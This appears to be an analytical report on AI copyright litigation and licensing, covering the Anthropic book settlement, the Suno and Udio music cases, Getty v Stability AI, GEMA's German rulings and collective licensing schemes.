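Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a chatbot on their books was lawful, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. The Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that another judge gave final approval to the resulting settlement on 20 July 2026. Anthropic will pay about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed 91 per cent of those books.

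Anthropic probably settled because of a July 2025 ruling that let the three authors represent other owners of the pirated books. American courts can award from $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work, with the highest sums reserved for wilful infringement. If the three authors had owned ten books between them, Anthropic would have risked at most $1.5 million. With 482,000 books, the range was about $362 million to $72 billion. The parties announced a settlement within six weeks of the ruling, before the trial planned for December.

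By that measure, the authors got about four times the legal minimum and 2 per cent of the maximum. The judge rejected objections that the total was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). She also rejected complaints that the lawyers were getting too much, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

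The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and pay these owners once for the copies, for which it had previously paid nothing. It covers only past conduct, gives Anthropic no licence for future training, and leaves authors free to sue over what its models produce. It also prevented an appeal that might have decided whether training on books is fair use.

Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer can buy a printed book, scan it and train on it without paying the author anything beyond the cover price. The $3,000 therefore compensates authors for piracy, not for training. Authors may not be able to repeat this success against a developer that obtained its books legally.

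### Record companies that sued and then licensed

Universal, Sony and Warner sued two AI music companies, Suno and Udio, in June 2024. Both companies defended their training as fair use. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Udio and Suno the following month. No court had yet ruled on the fair use defence in either case.

Before the lawsuits, Suno and Udio had trained their models without licences from the record companies, and users could take the songs anywhere. The settlements brought payments of undisclosed size and licences for new models. Artists can choose whether to let the services use their voices and work. Udio agreed to keep generated songs on its own platform, and Suno promised to retire its old models and restrict downloads. Universal and Sony did not join Warner's settlement with Suno.

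The most likely trigger for the deal was Anthropic's agreement in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, which showed how much a developer could owe for using an illegal source. That same month, the record companies added a claim that Suno had copied songs from YouTube by bypassing its technical protections. The timing suggests a link, but the companies negotiated in private and may already have been close to a deal.

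### Getty Images and the split between courts

Getty's case against Stability AI shows that an expensive lawsuit can win very little. Getty sued in London in January 2023 over Stable Diffusion, an image generator. By the end of the trial in 2025, Getty had dropped most of its copyright case.

| Getty's claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Stability infringed copyright by training the model in the UK | Getty dropped the claim because it had no evidence that the training took place there |
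| The model produced infringing images | Getty dropped the claim after Stability blocked the prompts |
| Bringing the finished model into the UK infringed copyright | The judge rejected the claim and Getty appealed |
| Generated images carried Getty's trade marks | Getty won in part |

Tobitt (2025) reports why Getty dropped the training claim, and SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* explains what happened to the claim about outputs. Getty came quite close to winning its claim about importing. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the judge found evidence that Stability had trained on Getty's pictures, probably in the United States, and accepted that downloads in the UK counted as importation. But the model's weights did not store copies of the pictures, so the model was not an "infringing copy".

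Getty argues that a model can be an "infringing copy" without containing a copy, as long as making it in the UK would have infringed copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. She noted in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court, 2025) that Getty had pursued its abandoned claims "at vast expense". She had the court order record that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later say she had ruled on them. English courts therefore still have not decided whether training in the UK infringes copyright.

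The Court of Appeal heard Getty's case in November 2026 and does not appear to have published a judgment by early December. The ruling will leave some questions open, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Even if Getty wins, Stability may avoid most of the consequences because only the downloadable version of the model enters the UK, as Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, points out. The web version runs on servers abroad and would presumably not infringe.

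The lawsuit has not produced a licence, but Stability did block the prompts. It had also retired every version of the disputed models by December 2025, though AI companies replace old models even when no one sues.

A Munich court reached very different conclusions in a case that the music collecting society GEMA brought against Suno. *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' union publication *The Freelance*, reports that the court examined six sample songs and found infringement in four ways: Suno had copied the songs for training in the United States, its model had memorised them, it offered that model to the public, and the model reproduced them in its output. The court also found that Suno had got round YouTube's download restrictions, as the record companies alleged in America. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards some of a song's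 data but still contains the song.

The court considered American fair use law at length and still found the training unlawful. If higher courts agree, developers will gain less by training abroad, because a German collecting society could sue them in Germany over copying done in America. But this was a first-instance decision, and American courts don't have to follow it. German courts don't always side with rightsholders either. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeal court rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded his picture while building a dataset for AI training.

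The EU's highest court has not yet decided whether Google can be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles. One of the court's advisers has suggested that it could be, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to.

American law is no clearer after the Third Circuit's September ruling against Ross, the legal research company. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* quotes the court's description, which treats AI training like any other copying. But Ross, unlike most chatbot developers, was building a direct competitor to Westlaw.

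Authors disagree about the ruling. Authors Alliance, a group that favours wide access to its members' work, argued in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court was wrong to protect Westlaw's case summaries. It cited the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

### Would the companies have agreed anyway?

A rival explanation is that companies made these deals because they needed something, and that the strikes and lawsuits mattered little. Decent evidence supports this. OpenAI licensed the Associated Press's archive in July 2023, five months before The New York Times sued it. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice and music tools, launched a music generator in 2025 with licences from Merlin, an agency for independent record labels, and Kobalt, a music publisher, neither of which had sued it.

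The studios also had their own reasons to limit AI writing. American copyright law requires a human author, as a federal court confirmed in August 2023, during the writers' strike. A studio that replaced its writers with AI might have been unable to stop others from copying the script. The studios therefore gave up less than it seemed when they promised not to replace writers with AI.

But Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to end a lawsuit, not to meet a commercial need. It already had the books, and the settlement gave it no right to use them in future. Commercial need also doesn't easily explain why Udio stopped its customers from downloading their own songs, which made its product less attractive. The best sign of pressure is a term that costs a company money and brings it nothing except an end to the dispute.

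For most licences, it is hard to tell how much the developer wanted the recordings and how much it wanted to avoid a lawsuit. Suppose a developer would pay 10 for clean, well-organised recordings even if no one could sue it. If using unlicensed recordings also carries an expected legal cost of 30, it will pay up to 40 for a licence that removes that risk. Its demand for the recordings and the threat of a lawsuit then both help explain the price. Lawsuits may also influence deals between companies that never sued each other. ElevenLabs, for example, signed its music licences after the record companies had sued its competitors.

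A better test would compare payments for future use between owners who sued and owners of similar catalogues who didn't. Outsiders can't do this because the contracts are secret.

### Who is left out

The Anthropic settlement left out most of the pirated books. To qualify, a book needed a US copyright registration, made before the piracy or soon after publication. Many self-published and foreign authors had never registered their work because copyright doesn't require registration. They can still sue separately, but they can't claim the statutory damages that made the class action so threatening.

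Illustrators are still waiting for a ruling on their main claims. Artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023 in the first copyright class action against image generators, and later added Runway. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the hearing on whether the artists can represent others is set for 29 September 2027, after the artists asked for a new schedule. Until the judge decides, the companies face claims from only a handful of plaintiffs, as Anthropic did before July 2025.

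A union contract protects performers when they work for a company that has signed it. A non-union voice actor who records an audiobook for a small firm lacks that protection and may sign away the right to imitate her voice in return for a modest fee. If union rules make human performers more expensive, some producers may hire more non-union actors, although the union restricts its members' work on productions that haven't signed.

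People depicted in deepfakes are worse off still, because they have no employer to strike against and usually don't own the copyright in photographs that other people took of them. In the United States, Congress passed the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without the consent of the person depicted and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act applies to every platform it covers, which no strike or licence could have achieved.

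### How private deals compare with codes

| | Whom it protects | What the public can read | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors' 2026 contract | Performers working for companies that signed | Detailed summary | Four years |
| Anthropic settlement | Owners of about 482,000 books | The agreement and court orders | One payment for past conduct |
| Record companies' AI licences | Artists and songwriters in the licensed catalogues | Announcements without prices | Mostly undisclosed |
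| EU code for general-purpose AI | Any rightsholder, but only against signatories | Full text | Until the signatory withdraws |

The EU code has by far the widest coverage but offers each author very little. A private deal can offer much more because the company knows roughly how many people it will have to pay.

Keeping a licence's terms secret helps the parties to it but hurts everyone who negotiates later. A small record label can't ask for what Universal got if it doesn't know what that was. A judge has to approve a class settlement in public, so every author and publisher who negotiates with a developer can see the $3,000 figure. They can use it as a starting point, though an imperfect one, since it measures the cost of piracy.

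Private deals are also harder to abandon than codes. A studio can't leave its contract with the actors when a cheaper synthetic performer appears, whereas a signatory can withdraw from the EU code at any time. Private deals are weakest when they expire, because a developer has reason to renew a licence only if it still wants new material or fears a lawsuit, and both may change by then. Meta's decision not to renew its Australian news deals is a precedent.

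### Collective licences

Collective licences are meant to bring small copyright owners into the market. A society represents thousands of them, sells one licence for all their works and shares out the money. The UK's Copyright Licensing Agency announced in April 2025 that it would develop a licence for generative AI training with societies representing authors and publishers. The licence was mainly for owners who couldn't negotiate for themselves. STIM, the Swedish society for songwriters, launched an AI licence that September.

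The payments may be small. If a developer paid £20 million a year for a licence covering two million works, the average would be £10 a work before costs, so an author might reasonably prefer to keep the right to refuse.

A collecting society also needs a way to make developers buy its licence. In 2024, GEMA proposed a licence that would give its members 30 per cent of an AI music service's net income. It sued OpenAI that November and Suno two months later, and won both cases at first instance. The lawsuits gave developers a reason to take the licence seriously. German law on collecting societies also helped GEMA bring the Suno case in Germany, which an individual songwriter might not have had the same help to do.

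Some countries allow extended collective licensing, in which a society can license non-members' works unless they opt out. This gives a developer much wider coverage. Spain's culture ministry proposed it for AI training in November 2024 but withdrew the plan about two months later after creators objected. They had not asked the society to license their work, and many did not want it licensed at all.
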